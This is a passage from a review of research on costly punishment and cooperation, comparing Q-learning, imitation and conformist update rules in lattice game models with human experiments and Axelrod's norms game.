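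Without punishment, about 47% of players cooperate. When the cost of punishing is low, cooperation rises smoothly with the fine. When the cost is high, cooperation almost disappears under weak fines. At a cost of 0.4, cooperation collapses at fines of 0.60, 0.61 and 0.62 but is high at 0.63.

The payoff rules help explain why weak fines do harm. The table shows how much a player gains on average in the current round by cooperating instead of defecting, when each fine costs the punisher 0.4.

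| Cooperating neighbours | No punishment | Fine of 0.2 | Fine of 0.63 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.40 | −0.72 | −0.72 |
| 1 | −0.40 | −0.60 | −0.51 |
| 2 | −0.40 | −0.48 | −0.31 |
| 3 | −0.40 | −0.36 | −0.10 |
| 4 | −0.40 | −0.24 | 0.10 |

A player with few cooperating neighbours would have many defectors to punish if it cooperated and would face few punishers if it defected. Costly punishment therefore makes cooperating less attractive to it than no punishment would. With a fine of 0.2, this holds even when half of the neighbours cooperate. If punishing cost nothing, no figure in the table would be below −0.40, so fines could only help cooperation.

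Even at a fine of 0.63, cooperating gives a higher immediate payoff than defecting only if all four neighbours cooperate, and then only slightly. Best responders starting from an even mixture and facing these average payoffs would need a fine above 1.4, because cooperating would have to be the better reply to two cooperators and two defectors. Q-learners cooperate at less than half that fine because they also consider future payoffs. A neighbour who cooperates in the next round is worth at least 1.1 more to a cooperator than one who defects, so losing 0.31 now can be worthwhile if it makes a neighbour noticeably more likely to cooperate.

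### How the Q-tables lead to two outcomes

Zhao and colleagues tracked the Q-table values over time, with a fine of 1 and a cost of 0.525. At first, players had no clear preference. They then came to prefer defecting in all six states, and cooperation fell. Much later, players on average came to prefer cooperating in the four states with at least two cooperators, counting the player itself, but still preferred defecting in the two states with one or none.

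These preferences allow a cluster of cooperators to grow, but not to shrink. Suppose everyone follows them and a straight border separates cooperators from defectors. A defector on the border has one cooperating neighbour, so it keeps defecting. If it cooperates by chance, there are two cooperators including itself, so it keeps cooperating. The defectors on either side of it now have two cooperating neighbours, so they switch too, and cooperation spreads along the whole row. A border cooperator who defects by chance still has three cooperating neighbours, so it cooperates again in the next round.

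In one run with a fine of 1 and a cost of 0.5, an initial round patch of cooperators stayed compact as it expanded over tens of millions of steps. Zhao and colleagues compare the process to droplets forming in a vapour. From a random start, cooperators first decline almost everywhere, and the outcome depends on whether a few compact clusters form before the cooperators disappear. In two runs with the same parameters, including a fine of 1 and a cost of 0.525, cooperation took over the lattice in one and vanished in the other.

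The outcome also depends on history. Zhao and colleagues kept the fine at 1 and gradually raised the cost of punishment from 0 to 1, then lowered it again. Over a range of costs, cooperation was high while the cost was rising and close to zero while it was falling. The Q-tables suggest that this happens because players in an uncooperative population are rarely among several cooperators, so they have little opportunity to learn that cooperating in that situation is worthwhile. Cooperation restarts only once the cost has fallen far enough.

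Less surprisingly, cooperation fell, often abruptly, as the temptation to defect increased, and it generally rose with the probability that cooperators punish.

Every cooperator in this model has the same chance of having to punish. A player cannot learn to cooperate and leave the punishing to others, so the model excludes second-order free riding. Chen, Szolnoki and Perc made the same assumption in their imitation model of shared punishment, which has the same limitation. With a punishment cost of 0.4, a cooperator who could choose never to punish would save 0.08 per round for each defecting neighbour. The Q-learning model therefore shows how Q-learners respond to fines that cooperators have to impose, but not whether Q-learners would choose to impose them.

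The collapse of cooperation under weak fines depends on the same assumption. Players abandon cooperation because cooperators must also punish, at a high cost. If players could stop punishing but keep cooperating, cooperation might settle near the 47% it reaches without punishment.

### Q-learners who can choose to punish, mixed with conformists

In Fan and colleagues' model, players on a lattice choose between cooperating without punishing, cooperating and punishing, and defecting. Two cooperators of either kind earn 1 each, and a defector earns b, between 1 and 2, from a cooperator who doesn't punish. When a punisher meets a defector, the punisher loses 0.1 and the defector loses 0.5. All other payoffs are 0.

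Some players are Q-learners and the rest are conformists, who ignore payoffs. A conformist with four neighbours almost always keeps its strategy if at least three of them share it, almost always drops it if at most one does, and is equally likely to keep or drop it if two do.

Counting punishers as cooperators, Fan and colleagues found the most cooperation when about 40% of the players were conformists and the least when about 80% were. With no conformists, defectors outnumbered non-punishing cooperators once b exceeded about 1.2. The threshold was about 1.6 with 40% conformists and about 1.3 with 80%.

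At b = 1.3, a defector earns 1.3 from a neighbour who cooperates without punishing but only 0.8 from a punisher, while a cooperator earns 1 from either. A player therefore earns more by cooperating than by defecting if punishers make up more than 60% of its contributing neighbours. Above b = 1.5, defecting earns more even against a punisher, which may be why cooperation breaks down around this value even in the best mixture.

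In that mixture, conformists gather in large clusters and hold them together, because one in the middle shares its strategy with all its neighbours and has no reason to change. The average cluster centred on a conformist was roughly a thousand times as large as the average cluster centred on a Q-learner. Conformists also keep punishing as long as most of their neighbours do, however much this lowers their payoffs.

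Q-learners mostly occupy the edges, where they meet defectors and respond to payoffs. After punishers nearly die out early in a run, Q-learners start punishing again, which makes defecting less rewarding nearby. In the simulations, the shares of the three strategies changed first among Q-learners and then among conformists. Fan and colleagues describe the Q-learners as leaders and the conformists as followers who maintain what the leaders establish.

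When 80% of the players are conformists, there are too few Q-learners to do this. Punishers are more common than at lower shares of conformists, but they cluster together and rarely meet a defector. The remaining Q-learners tend to defect, and conformists follow them. Changing the fine or the cost then has a weaker and less regular effect on cooperation than with 40% conformists.

The pattern was almost the same on a small-world network in which every player had the same number of links. It was weaker on a scale-free network, where the outcome depended more on chance.

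### What the mixture leaves open

Fan and colleagues fix each player's update rule for the whole run, so the peak at 40% does not show that a population would ever reach that mixture. If Q-learners and conformists earned different amounts, players might switch rules, and the helpful mixture might not last.

It is also hard to tell how much of the benefit comes from punishment, because conformity can help cooperation even without it, as Fan and colleagues note from earlier work. Their best evidence for a joint effect is that larger fines raise cooperation most clearly when 40% of players are conformists. Comparing the same mixtures with and without the option to punish would separate the two effects better.

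The level of cooperation can be misleading when the share of conformists is high. When everyone is a conformist, no strategy has an advantage, and the three are about equally common. Cooperation is then about 0.6, mainly because two of the three strategies count as cooperation, so this high level doesn't show whether punishment works.

The Q-learners also have less information than those of Zhao and colleagues. Their state is only their own last action, so they cannot learn to behave differently in cooperative and uncooperative neighbourhoods. They return to punishing in the simulations even though cooperating without punishing never earns less in the same round. One possible reason is that, with a learning rate of 0.8, a player's estimate of an action's value depends mostly on the last time it tried that action. A player that last punished when most of its neighbours cooperated may overrate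 punishing.

Fan and colleagues suggest that the Q-learners in the mixture could represent machines and the conformists could represent the people around them. The simulations do not test this interpretation.

*A layered strategy updating mechanism for spatial public goods game with punishment* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) combines Q-learning with imitation (the Fermi rule) rather than conformity. Fan and colleagues report that cooperation in this model depends in complex ways on the fine, the cost of punishing and the discount factor. A purely imitative model has no counterpart to the discount factor, but in this one the value that players place on the future matters even though imitation is part of the update rule.

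In *LMFPPO-UBP*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) study neural-network agents under fines that cost the punishers nothing. They credit layered updating with allowing cooperation at markedly lower synergy factors than static punishment does. However, the lower threshold alone does not show which part of the combined rule is responsible.

### The same border under two rules

The next table isolates the effect of the update rule by keeping everything else the same. It shows a defector in two positions, using the payoffs of Zhao and colleagues with a fine of 1 and a cost of 0.525.

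| Position of the defector | Its average payoff | Payoff of the cooperator beside it | What the defector would earn by cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a straight border | 0.9 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| Alone inside a cluster | 3.6 | 2.8 | 4.0 |

On the straight border, an imitator compares 0.9 with 2.8 and starts to cooperate, while a player looking only at its own immediate payoff compares 0.9 with 0.4 and keeps defecting. Inside the cluster, a defector earns more than its neighbours, so imitators copy it and defection spreads. But the defector would earn even more by cooperating, so a best responder or an experienced Q-learner in its place would go back to cooperating.

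Imitation therefore helps cooperators advance along straight borders, but it leaves their clusters vulnerable to defectors who appear inside them. Updating from one's own payoffs makes borders harder to move, but clusters can recover from such defectors once fines are high enough.

Exploration at a rate of about one in a hundred nearly eliminated cooperation among the imitators of Helbing and colleagues, while the Q-learners of Zhao and colleagues explore at the same rate and can still reach almost full cooperation. This may be because neighbours don't copy a Q-learner who defects by chance inside a cluster of cooperators, and the Q-learner itself has a reason to return to cooperating.

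Imitators copy complete strategies from one another, whereas each Q-learner has to learn for itself. Cooperation still spreads among Q-learners because cooperators change the payoffs and states of their neighbors.

The clusters also differ from those under imitation, where punishers and plain cooperators separate into their own clusters. Compact clusters form in the model of Zhao and colleagues, but that model has no plain cooperators, so this separation cannot occur. In the model of Fan and colleagues, the large clusters depend on conformists.

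Q-learners without conformists or punishment tend to form looser groups. Du, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping the learning signal in a combined Q-learning rule*, rewarded Q-learners partly for a reputation that rises when they cooperate. Clusters grew as reputation made up more of the reward, but their borders stayed less regular than under imitation, and small groups of defectors survived inside them.

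### Where the models differ in more than the update rule

| | Helbing and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues | Fan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game | Public goods game in five overlapping groups | Prisoner's dilemma with four neighbours | Prisoner's dilemma with four neighbours |
| Punishing | Separate strategy | Comes with cooperating | Separate action |
| What players respond to | A neighbour's payoff | Own payoffs and the number of cooperators nearby | Own payoffs and own last action, or the local majority |
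| Exploration | None in the main model | 1% | 2% among Q-learners |
| Length of run | Up to a million iterations | At least ten million rounds | 50,000 rounds |

The first two dilemmas are about equally strong. At r = 3.8 in the model of Helbing and colleagues, a contributor gives up 0.24 in each group and the other four members gain 3.04 in total, about 13 times as much. In the game of Zhao and colleagues, the others gain 11 times what the cooperator gives up.

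The critical fines are also similar when measured against what a defector saves. Imitating punishers eliminate defectors once a defector surrounded by punishers loses about 1.4 times what it saves by defecting. The Q-learners jump to high cooperation once a defector surrounded by cooperators loses, on average, about 1.3 times what it saves. The similarity may be a coincidence, because punishing costs the imitators about a third of the fine and the Q-learners nearly two-thirds.

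Learning takes much longer than copying, however. In the example with r = 3.8, punishers spreading by imitation displaced all plain cooperators within 1,000 iterations. The Q-learners of Zhao and colleagues had barely formed any preferences by then, and some of their clusters took millions of rounds to grow. A result that takes so many rounds poorly predicts what people would do in a few dozen rounds, even if they learned from their own payoffs.

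For second-order free riding, the closest comparison is between Helbing and colleagues' imitators and Fan and colleagues' population of Q-learners without conformists, since players in both can contribute without punishing. Among the imitators, punishers take over the population if the fine is high enough. Among the Q-learners, punishment recovers after nearly disappearing, but defectors still outnumber cooperators at the end of the run that Fan and colleagues describe. A fairer test of Q-learning would let players choose whether to punish and, as in Zhao and colleagues' model, tell them how many of their neighbours cooperate.

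## How people update in experiments with punishment

Whether punishers survive in these models depends heavily on the update rule, so it matters which rule people follow. Most experiments on this question use a prisoner's dilemma without punishment, and therefore don't measure how people decide whether to punish.

### Copying and exploring on a small lattice

In *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games* (2010), Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues had 400 biology students play in groups of 16 on a four-by-four lattice. In 15 groups, everyone kept the same four neighbours for all 25 rounds. In the other ten, players moved to random new sites after every round. In each round, students chose whether to cooperate or defect, and the choice applied to all four neighbours. Two cooperators earned 30 cents each, two defectors earned 10 cents each, and a defector earned 40 cents from a cooperator,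 who got nothing. After each round, the students saw what their neighbours had done and earned.

At first, 62% of choices in the fixed groups were consistent with copying the best earner in the neighbourhood. The share of inconsistent choices shrank by about 4% of its value per round, from 38% to roughly 15% by the end. Some of these inconsistent choices came from students who had no different choice to copy because all four neighbours had done the same as they had. In that position, defectors switched to cooperating 25% of the time and cooperators switched to defecting 28%.

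A player choosing at random would switch half the time, so these rates are consistent with about half of all decisions being random. In the lattice simulations of Helbing and colleagues, an exploration rate of about one in a hundred was already enough to break up the clusters.

The students responded to payoffs. Fitting the Fermi rule to their choices gives a noise parameter K of about 0.83 euros, in a game where a round paid between 0 and 1.60 euros. When the best-earning neighbour who had chosen the other action earned 50 cents more than a student, the student switched to that action about 65% of the time.

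Cooperation did not differ significantly between fixed and changing neighbours. It started at about 70% and declined in both treatments. When Traulsen and colleagues simulated imitators who explored as much as the students did, fixed and changing neighbours again gave almost the same result.

Some of this exploration was probably deliberate. A cooperator surrounded by cooperators may defect to exploit them, as a best responder would. But a defector surrounded by defectors reduces its payoff from 40 cents to nothing by cooperating, so best response cannot explain the other 25%.

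Exploration rates this high are within the range where contributors did well in the well-mixed model of exploration with punishment. However, this experiment could not test whether people try punishing as readily as they try cooperating.

### Imitation or coincidence

Imitation is hard to identify in such data because defectors usually earn the most, so a student who defects for any reason appears to be copying the best earner. In *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012) reanalysed data from the same 400 students to see how much of the apparent imitation was coincidence. They kept each student's choices but randomly reassigned the neighbours 10,000 times. About 75% of choices in the real data looked like imitation, which was only slightly more than in the shuffled data, though the difference was statistically significant.

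*Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* reports a similar experiment on a 13 by 13 lattice. More than 70% of choices were consistent with copying the best earner, but the same research group later treated the experiment as showing no evidence of imitation. The paper also simulated players who always copied the best earner. These simulated players ended up with either no cooperation or almost complete cooperation, never the intermediate level that people reached.

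A pattern that researchers call moody conditional cooperation fits the results better. In this pattern, a player's response to the neighbours depends on the player's own last action, or "mood". People who had cooperated in the last round were more likely to cooperate again if more of their neighbours had cooperated. People who had defected did not respond this way, and among the 400 students they became slightly less likely to cooperate as more neighbours did.

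In *Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks*, Cimini and Sánchez (2014) looked for an update rule that could produce this pattern. Their simulated players cooperate with probability q after defecting and with probability px + r after cooperating, where x is the share of neighbours who cooperated. After each round, the players revise q, p and r using one of seven rules.

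| Update rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Four rules for copying based on payoffs, including the Fermi rule | Cooperation depends on the network and often disappears, and the values of q, p and r that survive mostly differ from run to run |
| Copying a neighbour regardless of payoffs | Cooperation stays near its starting level |
| Best response | Everyone defects |
| Reinforcement learning with an aspiration level | About 30% cooperation on every network, with q, p and r close to those in experiments |

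The successful rule resembles the aspiration rules described earlier more than Q-learning, because players who use it give no weight to future payoffs. The result in the table assumes that players aspire to a payoff between those from mutual defection and mutual cooperation. If they adjust their aspirations to what they earn, cooperation settles at about 20%, again regardless of the network.

This is indirect evidence for own-payoff updating, because Cimini and Sánchez compared the rules with overall patterns of behaviour rather than with each person's successive choices. Their imitators also copy one another's values of q, p and r, which a real participant could not see. The poor fit of imitation is therefore stronger evidence against copying a neighbour's whole way of responding than against copying the neighbour's last action.

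Public goods experiments also suggest that people learn from their own payoffs. *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment* (Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay, 2024) cites a meta-analysis of 237 public goods games in which people were quicker to learn to defect when it was easier to discover that defecting earned them the most.

### Hiding the neighbours' earnings

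A more direct test for imitation is to hide the information it requires. Grujić and Lenaerts (2020), in *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, had 144 people play 50 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, again in groups of 16 with four fixed neighbours. Eighty of them could see their neighbours' choices and earnings, and the other 64 could see only the choices.

Cooperation started at about 50% and fell to about 30% within roughly ten rounds, whether or not people could see their neighbours' earnings. The overall distributions of cooperation and earnings did not differ significantly between the two treatments. But people who could see earnings responded more strongly to large payoff differences. In the fitted model, a ten-point increase in the payoff difference raised their odds of switching by about 90%, compared with about 30% for people who could not see earnings.

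The 30% cannot come from comparing earnings, since these participants did not know what their neighbours had earned. Part of what looks like imitation must therefore have another cause. For example, a cooperator surrounded by defectors earns little, and much less than its neighbours. It may switch to defection because its own payoff is low, even though it looks like it is imitating them.

Grujić and Lenaerts interpret the stronger response as evidence of imitation, but acknowledge that it might instead be an emotional reaction to seeing a large gap. The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks. The analysis treats each decision as independent, but each person made 50 decisions, and members of each 16-person group influenced one another.

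The studies differ on how much payoff comparisons matter, but in all of them people do much besides copy higher earners. Lim and Wittek cite earlier experiments of this kind as a reason to replace imitation with an aspiration rule. The results of Grujić and Lenaerts suggest that neither rule is enough on its own when people can see one another's earnings. For lattice models of punishment, the amount of exploration may matter more than the choice between these two rules.

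### Who punishes, and whether it pays

People pay to punish even when they have nothing to gain. In a public goods experiment by Fehr and Gächter (2002), participants learned what each group member had contributed and could then pay to reduce that person's earnings. *The Co-Evolution of Fairness Preferences and Costly Punishment* describes how participants joined a new group in every period, so a punisher could not benefit if a defector later began to contribute. In related experiments, people punished about as much when they received some of the feedback only after the last period.

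Players who care only about their own earnings have no reason to punish in this setting, whether they best respond or imitate others, so people may value punishing free riders for its own sake.

Punishers may also earn less when they meet the same partner repeatedly. *Punishment diminishes the benefits of network reciprocity in social dilemma experiments*, by Li, Jusup and colleagues, reports that in a 2008 study by Dreber and colleagues, the most successful players did not punish, and some pairs punished each other for several rounds without becoming more cooperative. If people copied the highest earners, punishment would decline, as it does among well-mixed imitators. However, punishment may not have caused the low earnings, because people with uncooperative partners have more reason to punish and would earn less anyway.

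*When Punishment Pays* argues that punishers in repeated games can gain overall, because they benefit when fined defectors start contributing. As with the Q-learners in fixed groups, punishers gain this way only if the group stays together.

People can also punish contributors, as some did in the 2008 experiment by Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter in 16 cities, which Rand and Nowak reanalysed. According to *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas*, each unit spent on punishment in that experiment took three from the target, so fining a contributor cost the same as fining a defector.

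### Long games and many kinds of game

Sparks and colleagues cite Gächter, Renner and Sefton (2008) for the finding that groups need many rounds before the benefits of punishment make up for its early costs. Their own experiment ran for 40 rounds, far longer than most, with 224 students in groups of four. Each round, a student could contribute up to 20 lab dollars, and every dollar contributed paid 0.40 lab dollars to each group member.

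In the 16 groups that could punish, each dollar spent on punishment reduced the target's earnings for the round by 10%. If three members contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing, the defector earns 44 and the others earn 24 each. A dollar of punishment takes 4.4 from the defector but would take 2.4 from a contributor. If each contributor spends one dollar punishing the defector, the defector is left with 30.8, which is less than the 32 that contributing would have earned.

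Contributions rose throughout the 40 rounds in these groups. In another 14 groups, members could express disapproval but not impose fines. Their contributions peaked in the seventh round and then declined, and by the end they were no higher than in groups with neither option. People thus learned to ignore disapproval that had no effect on their earnings. Own-payoff updating predicts this, but so does imitation, since people who ignored the disapproval would earn more.

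Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, tested punishment under a much wider range of conditions. They recruited 7,100 people online and varied 14 features of the game, including group size (2 to 20), length (1 to 30 rounds), the return on contributions and the cost of punishing. Every game with punishment had an otherwise identical counterpart in which nobody could punish.

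The researchers measured welfare on a scale where 0 is what a group earns if nobody contributes and 1 is what it earns if everyone contributes fully, without any punishment or reward. They ran a first set of experiments to find patterns and a second set to check them.

| | First set, no punishment | First set, punishment | Second set, no punishment | Second set, punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
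| Average contribution | 73% | 80% | 74% | 82% |
| Welfare | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.68 |

Without fines or rewards, the welfare score would equal the share contributed. In the first set, the gap between the 80% contributed and the welfare score of 0.63 suggests that groups lost roughly a sixth of the possible gains from cooperation to fines and the cost of imposing them. The fall in welfare in the second set was smaller and just short of statistical significance.

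The effects of punishment varied widely around these averages. In the second set, punishment reduced welfare by 44% in one kind of game and raised it by 29% in another. In the first set, the effects ranged from a 44% reduction to a 43% increase. Whether group members could communicate was the best predictor of the effect. Longer games also made punishment more effective, by an amount that depended on whether members could communicate. The models discussed so far don't include communication, which may be the feature that matters most in these experiments.

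Whether people could see one another's earnings was also among the six best predictors. Imitation requires this information, but the same display showed how much punishment others had received, so the predictor's importance is not clear evidence of imitation.

### Punishment with fixed neighbours

*Network Architecture and Mutual Monitoring in Public Goods Experiments* (2010) notes that many experiments in which punishment supports cooperation let every group member observe and punish every other. These experiments therefore do not resemble a lattice.

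In an experiment published in 2018, Li, Jusup and colleagues had 225 students at two Chinese universities play a prisoner's dilemma for 50 rounds, each with two partners at a time. In one treatment, the partners changed at random every round. In the other two, the players formed a ring and kept the same two neighbours, and in one of these they could punish as well as cooperate or defect.

A player who cooperates loses 1, and the partner gains 3. A player who defects gains 1, and the partner loses 1. A player who punishes loses 1, and the partner loses 4. The table gives medians.

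| Treatment | Cooperation | Defection | Punishment | Payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random partners | 4% | 96% | Not available | 0.62 |
| Fixed neighbours | 38% | 62% | Not available | 1.52 |
| Fixed neighbours with punishment | 37% | 52% | 7% | 0.58 |

People cooperated much more when their neighbours were fixed, but adding punishment did not increase cooperation further and removed the gain in payoffs. People mostly punished when they would otherwise have defected. After the first ten rounds, cooperation rose slowly when punishment was unavailable and fell when it was available. Cooperators were less likely to have other cooperators as neighbours when punishment was available.

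With four fixed neighbours, median cooperation was only about 9%, with or without punishment. More cooperative players earned more than others in the two-neighbour ring without punishment, but less than others with four neighbours and punishment.

Li, Jusup and colleagues suggest three reasons why punishment may fail to increase cooperation. People may take a fine as an attempt to hurt them and retaliate instead of cooperating. Large losses may discourage them and make their play less coherent. Punishment also weakens the link between cooperating and earning more, so players have less chance to learn it. The third explanation fits own-payoff updating best, though the experiment did not test the three separately.

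The result is a reason for caution about the lattice models, but it does not test them directly. In the simulations, a punishing cooperator contributes and fines only defectors. In the experiment, people who punish do not cooperate in that round, and they choose at the same time as their neighbours, so they may fine someone who has just begun to cooperate. The fine is also the same whatever its target does. Defecting therefore earns 2 more than cooperating whether the neighbour cooperates (4 instead of 2), defects (0 instead of −2) or punishes (−3 instead of −5). Punishment can make cooperation worthwhile only by changing what neighbours do in later rounds.

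Fixed neighbours have raised cooperation without punishment, but they made no difference to the 400 students of Traulsen and colleagues. One proposed explanation is that the benefit to a single neighbour must exceed the total cost of cooperating with all of them, but this condition is a rough guide at best. Those students did not meet it, since the benefit was 30 cents and the total cost 40 cents. In the two-neighbour ring, however, cooperation rose even though the benefit only equalled the total cost, at 4 each. Grujić and Lenaerts used a benefit of 5 and a total cost of 4, which met the condition, and expected 45% to 60% of choices to be cooperative, but found only 30% to 40%.

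Other experiments suggest that the effect of punishment depends on its cost and severity. *Low-cost, high-impact altruistic punishment promotes cooperation cascades in human social networks* (Bond, 2019) found that cooperation spread from person to person in every version of a game, but spread further and lasted longer when punishment was cheap and severe. By contrast, *If Cooperation Is Likely Punish Mildly* (Jiang, Perc and Szolnoki, 2013) found that severe fines worked clearly better than mild ones only when cooperation was very unlikely without punishment, even though both cost the punisher the same.

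Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2015) found in *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment* that defectors in repeated two-player games were most likely to start cooperating if their partner cooperated. Punishment brought no further benefit and sometimes led to more defection and retaliation. In most of the models, players never retaliate by fining someone who fined them.

### Punishing when others do

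People also adjust their punishment to what others do. In *Conditional punishment*, Li, Molleman and van Dolder (2020) studied 999 people who each played one prisoner's dilemma online. If both players cooperated, each earned 18 points, and if both defected, each earned 16. If only one defected, the defector earned 25 and the cooperator 9. Players could then spend up to 10 points on punishing their partner, but only if the partner had defected. Each point spent reduced the partner's earnings by 3.

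Before learning the outcome, participants stated how much they would punish in a range of situations. About half saw different levels of cooperation in an earlier group of players, and the rest saw different levels of punishment. The earlier group had no effect on anyone's payoff.

In the first treatment, 64% of participants punished in at least one situation, and in the second, 55% did. Some punished equally in every situation. Others, whom the study calls norm enforcers, punished more when cooperation was more common. Their average rose from 1.6 points when almost nobody cooperated to 6.3 when almost everyone did. In the second treatment, conformist punishers raised their average from 0.8 to 6.5 points as the earlier group's punishment rose from none to the maximum.

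These results support the idea that conformity can help sustain punishment, as in Henrich and Boyd's model. But many people never punished, even when told that everyone else punished as much as possible. Conformity may also be weaker when people decide whether to cooperate. In the experiment by Traulsen and colleagues, fewer than half of the students cooperated even after all four neighbours had done so. That is a problem for lattice models in which conformists nearly always keep the strategy that most of their neighbours share.

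Relative payoffs seem to matter to some punishers too. Cooperators who punished equally in every situation most often spent 8 points. If the partner defected, this takes most of the punisher's own earnings but removes the partner's lead, leaving both players with 1 point.

The threat was also large enough to make cooperation worthwhile on average. Participants spent about 2.7 points on punishment in the first treatment and 2.5 in the second, averaged over everyone and all situations. A defector would lose about 8.0 or 7.4 points as a result, slightly more than the 7 points they gained by defecting. A best responder who expected this would cooperate but not punish, because the game ended after the punishment stage.

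Li, Molleman and van Dolder then simulated populations with these types of punisher. Conformist punishers helped cooperation get started, because a few chance acts of punishment could prompt many more. Norm enforcers helped sustain cooperation once it was common. In the long run, cooperation prevails in their model if the share of unconditional punishers plus half the share of conditional punishers exceeds one half. If 30% punish unconditionally, for example, more than 40% must punish conditionally.

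The model keeps each person's type of punishment fixed, so it rules out second-order free riding by assumption: nobody can save money by becoming a non-punisher. Each person in the experiment played only one game, so the experiment cannot show whether people would keep the same type of punishment as they learned what punishing cost them.

Paying punishers to solve that problem can backfire. *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* (2025) reports an experiment with 950 people in which one person received $20 to keep or split equally with another. In some treatments, a third person could take $5 or $10 from the first, whether or not the first had shared, and in some of these the third person received a bonus for doing so. The bonuses made cooperation less stable. A bonus gives punishers a reason to fine people who share as well as people who don't, so fines provide less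 incentive to cooperate. Models in which punishers are reimbursed for the cost of punishment usually assume that they will still choose the right targets.

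## Trained artificial agents that can punish

It is easier to tell where punishment comes from in software agents than in people, who bring their own habits of punishing to an experiment. Agents have only what their designers give them and what they then learn. In most of the studies below, agents pay to punish only if the design rewards them for punishing, fines them for not punishing, or leaves them no choice.

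### Axelrod's norms game

The political scientist Robert Axelrod published an early model of this kind, the norms game, in 1986. Mahmoud, Griffiths and colleagues set out its rules and repeated his simulations in *Establishing norms with metanorms in distributed computational systems* (2015). Twenty agents each get four chances to defect per generation. Each chance has a probability S, drawn at random between 0 and 1, that any given agent will see the defection. An agent defects if its boldness is greater than S, and punishes a defection it sees with a probability equal to its vengefulness. Both traits have eight levels from 0 to 1.

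An agent that defects gains 3 points, and each of the other 19 agents loses 1. When an agent punishes a defector, the defector loses 9 points and the punisher loses 2. After each generation, agents whose scores are at least one standard deviation above the average leave two copies, those more than one standard deviation below leave none, and the rest leave one. Small random mutations keep changing the agents' traits.

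If average vengefulness is V, a defector can expect to lose 19 × 9 × S × V, or 171SV, to punishment. An agent with a boldness of 1 defects at every chance, so S averages 0.5. At the starting average of V = 0.5, it loses about 43 per defection and gains only 3, so bold agents soon disappear. But punishers still lose 2 each time they punish, so vengefulness falls too. Once V is below about 5%, a fully bold mutant scores higher than the others and its copies take over. This threshold is slightly higher than the 3.5% below which defecting raises the defector's own score, because selection depends on relative scores and defecting also lowers the scores of competitors.

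Of Axelrod's five runs of 100 generations, two ended with high boldness and almost no vengefulness, two ended with both traits low, and only one ended with agents that rarely defected and readily punished. When Mahmoud and colleagues extended their own runs to a million generations, the norm against defecting always collapsed.

Axelrod's remedy was a metanorm, which lets agents also punish anyone they see ignoring a defection. An agent that ignores a defection then expects to lose 162SV, while one that punishes it loses 2. In a fully vengeful population (V = 1), an agent therefore loses less by punishing whenever S is above about 1%. In Axelrod's short runs, the metanorm produced high vengefulness and low boldness.

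Nobody fines an agent for failing to enforce the metanorm, so agents could free ride by leaving that enforcement to others. Using a single trait, vengefulness, for both kinds of punishment hides this problem, because an agent cannot fine defectors and leave the fining of non-punishers to others. Similarly, in some other models players cannot contribute without also punishing.

Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances can be deceiving*, found that longer runs, slightly different parameters or changes to arbitrary assumptions could reverse Axelrod's results. In their runs of a million generations, the norm collapsed nearly 70% of the time even with the metanorm. When nobody defects, all scores are zero, so by Axelrod's rule every agent counts as a high scorer and leaves two copies. Half of the copies are then deleted at random, which makes vengefulness drift. When Mahmoud and colleagues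 let each agent leave one copy in this case, the norm collapsed 13% of the time.

Punishers among well-mixed imitators face the same drift once everyone contributes. Its effect also depends on the mutation rate, with collapse most common at intermediate rates. No runs collapsed at a mutation rate of 0.01%, 40% collapsed at 0.1%, and 13% collapsed at 1%. In a smaller set of ten runs per rate, collapse peaked at 80% of runs when the mutation rate was about 0.5%.

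### Replacing copying with learning

Mahmoud and colleagues wanted a method for systems such as file-sharing networks, where nobody can delete and duplicate the participants or read their private strategies. They first let low-scoring agents copy others. Copying the single best agent worked for 100 rounds but failed over a million, because the best agent was often one that had avoided the loss of score from punishing and had not been caught. Copying a random agent with an above-average score preserved the norm in every run, but this no longer worked once agents could fine a non-punisher only if they had seen the original defection themselves.

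Mahmoud and colleagues then replaced copying with learning from an agent's own scores. Each agent separately tracks what it has gained or lost by defecting, what it has lost by punishing, and what it has lost in penalties for not punishing. If it has lost more than it gained by defecting, it lowers its boldness by one level, and otherwise it raises it. If it has lost more by punishing than by not punishing, it lowers its vengefulness, and otherwise it raises it. One revision in a hundred is random. The norm survived in every run of a million rounds, even when agents had to see the defection first.

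The change matters partly because an agent can now revise each trait separately, but Mahmoud and colleagues mainly credit the small size of each revision. A mutant that rarely punishes can still influence other agents, but it shifts them only one level at a time, so they remain vengeful enough to fine it.

The algorithm also favors punishment in the way it breaks ties. An agent that has neither punished nor been fined for not punishing has zero in both accounts, and the rule then raises its vengefulness. If one agent defects once and nobody punishes anyone, the other 19 agents score −1, just below the average of −0.8, so they all revise their traits. Apart from any that explore, they become more vengeful, although nothing in their own experience has rewarded punishing. They also become bolder, but bold agents are soon fined. The tie-break works against the slow loss of vengefulness that ruined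 the norm under copying, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of learning.

The rule is also not purely own-payoff updating, because an agent changes only if its score is below the group's average. It then uses its own payoff records to determine how to change.

### Fewer neighbours, weaker punishment

In *Establishing norms with metanorms over interaction topologies* (Mahmoud, Griffiths and colleagues, 2017), the same learners interact only with their neighbours. The lattices are rings of 51 agents instead of square grids, and each agent has as many neighbours on one side as on the other.

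With one neighbour on each side, both traits ended fairly low and no stable norm formed, but agents with two on each side almost stopped defecting. Vengefulness kept rising with the number of neighbours until there were about 15 on each side. Enlarging the population to as many as 1,001 agents made no difference when each agent still had three neighbours on each side.

This norm is poorly suited to a sparse ring. With only two neighbours, a defector can expect to lose at most 18S, so defecting is profitable whenever S is below one sixth, even if both neighbours always punish what they see. The metanorm has no effect either, because an agent may fine a non-punisher only if it could also observe the defector, and on the sparsest ring no third agent is next to both. With three neighbours on each side, by contrast, two adjacent agents have four neighbours in common.

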